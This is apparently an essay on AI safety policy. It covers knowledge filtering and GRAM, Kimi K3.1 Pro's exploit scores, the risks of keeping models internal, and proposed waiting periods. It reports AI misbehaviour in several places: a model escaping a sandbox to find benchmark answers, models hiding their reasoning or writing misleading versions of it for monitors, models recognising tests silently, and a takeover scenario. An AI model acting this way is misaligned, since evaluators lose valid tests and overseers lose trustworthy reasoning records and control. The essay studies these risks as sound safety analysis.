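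O'Brien and colleagues found a worse problem with circuit breaking, another way of scrambling a model's processing of a subject. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A laboratory that adapted such a model for research could bring back the dangerous knowledge by accident. Unlike filtering, though, circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

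Keeping separate models avoids having to remove attack skills, but training a second frontier model would cost far more than the April experiment, whose agents ran on a model Anthropic already had.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes an alternative to filtering called GRAM, which adds a small block of parameters to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on virology always trains the virology block but only sometimes trains the shared part of the model, so much of the knowledge collects in the block. Switching the block off removes much of the model's skill in virology. One training run produced five versions of a model, where filtering would have needed five runs. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering.

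GRAM also works better than filtering when data is imperfectly labelled, which matters because no one can label trillions of tokens perfectly. When half the training data had no labels, a GRAM model with the sensitive blocks off was about as good on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data was about as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The GRAM model was therefore weaker in those subjects but still had some ability in them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

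GRAM helps against theft only if the laboratory stores the sensitive blocks somewhere else, and the same is true of any separate research model. If the laboratory keeps a complete version on its servers to sell to biologists, a thief can steal that version. The safer model then only reduces what the alignment team and its agents could misuse.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the link between coding and hacking

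The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried filtering out attack skills at full scale, though for hacking rather than biology. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3 whose weights anyone would be able to download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse.

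Moonshot had seen the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during training, and traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target.

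| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material included and by 47.7 points with it removed, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The difference in points may understate the effect, since a model that solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a very capable attacker, and a reduction of this size would probably not bring a model back below a threshold like OpenAI's High.

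Moonshot had the more modest aim of not advancing what freely available models can do, and it judged K3.1 Pro to be less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

The most likely explanation for the remaining 47.7 points, as for Mythos Preview's hacking skill, is that general training in coding and long tasks teaches much of what an attacker needs. Another possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, kept security knowledge from K3 that the cuts could not remove. A developer that filtered from the start of training might do better. Roland and colleagues did include cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they used research papers and measured how well the model predicted such text. Their result shows that knowledge about security can be separated, which is easier than separating the ability to break into a computer.

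A model can be good at coding while its hacking skills still lag for a while. AISI and its American counterpart tested K3's hacking skills for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 fell far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, and could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But K3 was already strong at programming. It scored 55.95% on a long-horizon coding test in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, compared with 61.2% for K3.1 Pro.

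A laboratory with a model like K3 would have had a system that was good at programming but fairly poor at writing exploits. That combination lasted about three months, until a modest gain in coding came with a huge gain in hacking. The low exploit score also did not mean that a sandbox could contain the model. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

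### What the research needs

Most alignment research doesn't need biology, and the filtering experiments found little or no loss of other abilities. If Anthropic had trained a version of Opus 4.6 without the dangerous biology, and the gap in its knowledge had held up in testing, a strict rule tied to biology might have allowed the April experiment.

Programming is different because coding and debugging make up much of an automated researcher's work. The April agents did well largely because they could diagnose failed experiments. A laboratory could choose a weaker programmer to stay below a cyber threshold, but it would give up the skill that made the agents useful. Leaving out exploit-writing tasks harms the research much less and seems worth doing, even if it removes only a sixth of the gain, but the laboratory would still have to contain the agent as though it could hack.

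Some of the knowledge an alignment researcher needs is also dangerous. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering AI papers that describe how a model could cheat on its training or sabotage its developers out of training data, so that models become less able and less inclined to do so. An agent trained that way would learn very little about the faults it was supposed to study. A developer could filter the training data for its products but not for its research agents, but then the agents working on the next model would be the ones with the most knowledge of sabotage.

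Filtering may not change a model's inclinations much. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

Research on misuse safeguards does need a model with the dangerous skill, because researchers can't test whether a filter catches good answers to weapons questions unless they have such answers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues faced this problem when they built their data filter. They had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they asked a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For one of their methods, they also trained a "canary model" on harmful text so that it would recognise similar text.

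A filtered model can do part of this work. Rathi and Radford trained one to refuse medical questions, and it refused new ones about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. But it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A safeguard for biologists has to make similarly fine distinctions, separating dangerous questions from harmless ones within the same field.

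Filtering's main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of this by keeping the dangerous documents in a database that only trusted users can open. A cleared safeguards team could then use the same model as everyone else, and the laboratory could log every document the team retrieved. The team would still need a model trained on unfiltered data to measure how much help an attacker could get from such a model.

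Developers have to plan all of this in advance, because they must filter the data before training, well before they can test whether the model would have crossed a threshold. A developer that waits for the test result can only use unlearning, which an attacker can easily reverse, or train another model.

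## Is it safer to keep such models inside the laboratory?

A developer might train a model that crosses a misuse threshold and keep it for internal research instead of releasing it. This would prevent misuse by customers, who were by far the largest source of risk in the illustrative figures. But the developer's staff and agents would then be working with a more capable model than anyone outside has. This difference, called the internal–public gap, could cause harm of its own.

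*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against a wide gap. The essay appeared in mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Its author tentatively recommends against delaying any release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

### How an internal model shapes its successor

The argument starts from a simplified cycle:

1. A company puts a new AI system to work on AI research, where it helps to build a more capable successor.
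2. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on AI research, and the cycle starts again.

Although the disaster comes after a release, the author thinks it is too late to start testing models when they are ready for release, because a successor's goals depend on the goals of the system that built it. By then, a misaligned successor may be able to fake good behaviour in the tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition between companies or countries would also add pressure to release such a useful system.

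In AI 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December. A descendant of Agent-5 kills humanity in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to intervene. A small group of people could use the same cycle for their own ends if they controlled the system doing the research and made its successors loyal to them.

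One reader commented that a model used internally is much more likely to take over than a released one. The author thinks a takeover from inside would require greater capability. If the reader is right, internal use is even more dangerous than the essay suggests.

Alignment research is part of this cycle too. When Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve the behaviour of a stronger model, it influenced that model's goals more directly than an agent that only makes chips run faster would. A misaligned agent in that position could do a lot of damage.

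### What outsiders lose

Legislators, journalists and customers mostly judge AI by the models they can try. If those models are months behind the ones inside the laboratory, people may not see how fast AI is improving until it is too late to respond. In the scenario AI 2027, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, which is partly why nobody acts effectively.

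A company with much better AI than everyone else could also gain too much power. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wrote that a widening gap could give a company great economic power or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, but it called these risks speculative.

Keeping a model inside the laboratory also denies access to outside defenders and safety researchers. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview seems a good compromise for finding and fixing software flaws, since a fix can protect everyone who uses the software. It does much less for public understanding, and the essay's author thinks limited releases miss most of the benefits of a full release.

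How far outsiders fall behind depends on the length of the delay and the speed of progress. At AISI's rate for hacking tasks, one doubling every 4.7 months, a four-month delay would let the internal model handle tasks about 1.8 times as long:

*2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8.*

If progress became twice as fast, the same delay would give a factor of about 3.3. Such a speedup may already be happening. In August, IFP noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. But METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

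The author's main example of a harmful delay is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally for four months without releasing. But the public got GPT-5.5, which was roughly as good at hacking, about two months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. A delay by one company does little to hide what AI can do if a rival releases a similar model, though it would hide much more if every leading company delayed its models under the same rule.

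### What release would cost

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delaying a dangerous model probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is less clear, because gradual releases teach people what risks the models pose and allow more defenders to prepare. In the long run, the worst threats may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. Society's handling of the whole transition would then matter more than any specific defence against today's biological or cyber attacks.

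According to the author, attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cyber, but refusals do less harm in biology because they hinder defenders less.

On balance, the author favours release unless the only concern is misuse over the next few weeks or months. That position depends on how much harm could happen in those months. The author considered the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos Preview quite low. But lessons from an early release would not make up for a pandemic, so the developer of a model past CB-2 should wait until its safeguards work, even if this widens the gap.

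A permanent but steady gap between internal and released models might be the best protection against misuse. Developers would release models only after defenders had used more capable ones for a while. The author sees some merit in this, but maintaining the gap would be expensive and take unusual discipline. If a company then abandoned this policy and released its best model, the public would face several months of progress at once.

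Release also speeds up AI research elsewhere, which the author thinks may be its biggest drawback. Rivals can use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. Dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, and the leading developer would have less time to spend on safety before rivals caught up. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. Such filters might hamper outside alignment researchers too, because much of their work uses the same code and methods.

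### Staff who doubt that release will ever be safe

By November 2026, some people in the industry were considering a permanent gap between internal and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

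The sources were anonymous, and the article has no measurements of the gap. But the problems the sources described were mainly about control. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors.

Withholding such a model from customers does little to address either problem. Misleading reasoning is especially worrying in automated alignment research, because people rely on written records to learn why an agent chose an experiment and whether its result is real.

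Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since one of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Anthropic had also begun to treat release and internal use as separate decisions. It paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on both. Better classifiers would be a reason to resume general releases, but not to lift the limits on employees' use.

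### Can a laboratory use a model only for alignment research?

The case for internal research is weaker if the same model also speeds up capabilities research, work that makes AI more powerful. A laboratory could promise to use the model only for alignment, but it would have constant reasons to break the promise. The model would already be running on its computers, and a small improvement to the next product could be worth a lot of money.

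Capabilities research is also easier to automate than alignment research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, points out that agents can improve a model's programming ability by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its score on a test. The best models' scores on one such test, SWE-bench Verified, rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment is harder to test because a model can fake good intentions, but not the ability to solve a hard problem. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

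Alignment also involves questions that no test can settle, such as what a model should do when the people in charge of it give conflicting instructions. Lermen therefore expects automation to speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

In Anthropic's August study, agents reduced all ten faults they worked on, so the difference is not absolute. But people had already built tests for those faults, and agents are likely to help least with faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

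Some research advances both alignment and capabilities. The methods from the April experiment, for example, could also help a developer train a model to be better at mathematics or programming when correct answers are scarce. A rule allowing only work labelled "alignment" would therefore permit some capabilities research, but excluding everything with a possible use in capabilities would forbid the April experiment.

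Checking what each agent is really doing would also be difficult. Lermen considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could get through roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that output. Other AI systems would have to read and summarise the rest, and people would need some reason to trust those summaries.

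A laboratory can more easily control what its own agents can access. It could limit alignment agents to small models, give them a fixed share of computing power, and require a person's approval before anyone used their results to train a frontier model. Some useful methods would still reach the capabilities teams, since people talk to each other and companies publish alignment research. But the laboratory would not have to guess the purpose of every experiment.

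### Moving resources instead of stopping work

IFP's proposal depends less on keeping the two kinds of research apart. The government would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. When a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safer uses, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer, and strengthening society's defences against AI.

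Alignment teams are usually small, so moving a modest share of a company's research agents to alignment can make a big difference. Suppose a company has 9,900 research agents working on capabilities and 100 on alignment. Moving 1,000 agents to alignment would shrink the capabilities workforce by about 10% and make the alignment workforce eleven times as large. Useful alignment research would grow by less than that if the new agents duplicated each other's work or people couldn't review all the results.

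Anthropic has done something similar with its human staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams. These employees should know a lot about how the models work, though they may need time to learn a different kind of research.

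If a model crosses a misuse threshold and is too dangerous to release, the company cannot use its spare computing power to serve that model to the public, but it can still serve older models or do safety research. Banning alignment research on the dangerous model would rule out one of the model's best remaining uses.

IFP leaves open which activities the government should restrict and whether it should influence where the resources go. Under its plan, capabilities could still improve much faster than they did in 2026, so moving resources to safety would not by itself guarantee that safety work kept up.

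### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes pausing AI development altogether but wants it to go slowly enough for people to manage the risks. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

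The waiting period's effect on safety research depends on how the rule is worded. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed rule, under which the new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during the wait. Read literally, this allows alignment research from the first day. The Straits Times describes Anthropic's own version as a wait before a new model helps to build its successors, which could also delay its use in training a successor to behave well. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes a wait before the company uses the model for internal AI research and development, which could delay nearly all automated alignment research.

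Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain, and their rough agreement is weak support for either because both rely on the same model of AI progress.

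If the previous model is only slightly worse, applying the wait to alignment research would reduce its output fairly little. Suppose a company has a new model every 120 days, and each makes a research agent 20% more productive than the last. If an agent using the older model produces 1 unit of work a month, an agent using the new one produces 1.2. With a 60-day wait, an agent would use the older model half the time and average 1.1, ignoring further growth. If the wait also extended a twelve-month window by two months, the agent's total output would rise from 14.4 units to 15.4.

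| Rule | Length of window | Monthly output per agent | Total alignment work per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 12 months | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| Wait covers all AI research | 14 months | 1.1 | 15.4 |
| Wait exempts alignment research | 14 months | 1.2 | 16.8 |

In this example, waiting produces more alignment work than not waiting, with or without the exemption, and the exemption more than doubles the gain. But the exemption also gives new models a role in alignment research before anyone has had much time to study them. A sensible compromise would let people immediately study the new model and use it for experiments on small models, but keep it from shaping its successor until the wait is over.

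The benefit also depends on what people do with the extra time. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. But the security work done during the delay could matter far more than those two or three days. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

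Amodei's wait would not necessarily narrow the internal–public gap. If a company needed three months to improve its misuse classifiers, a 14-day wait would let the unreleased model start building its successor eleven weeks before the public could use it. A 60-day wait would still let it start about a month before public release.

A footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends the opposite order for models that can automate all or nearly all AI research. It says companies should release such models before using them for that research, so that people can first learn how they behave in lower-stakes settings. Under this rule, a misuse threshold that prevented release would also prevent internal AI research. Unless the rule made an exception for alignment, the window for internal automated alignment research would close at the misuse threshold, even though the rule is meant to keep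 a misaligned model from building its successor.
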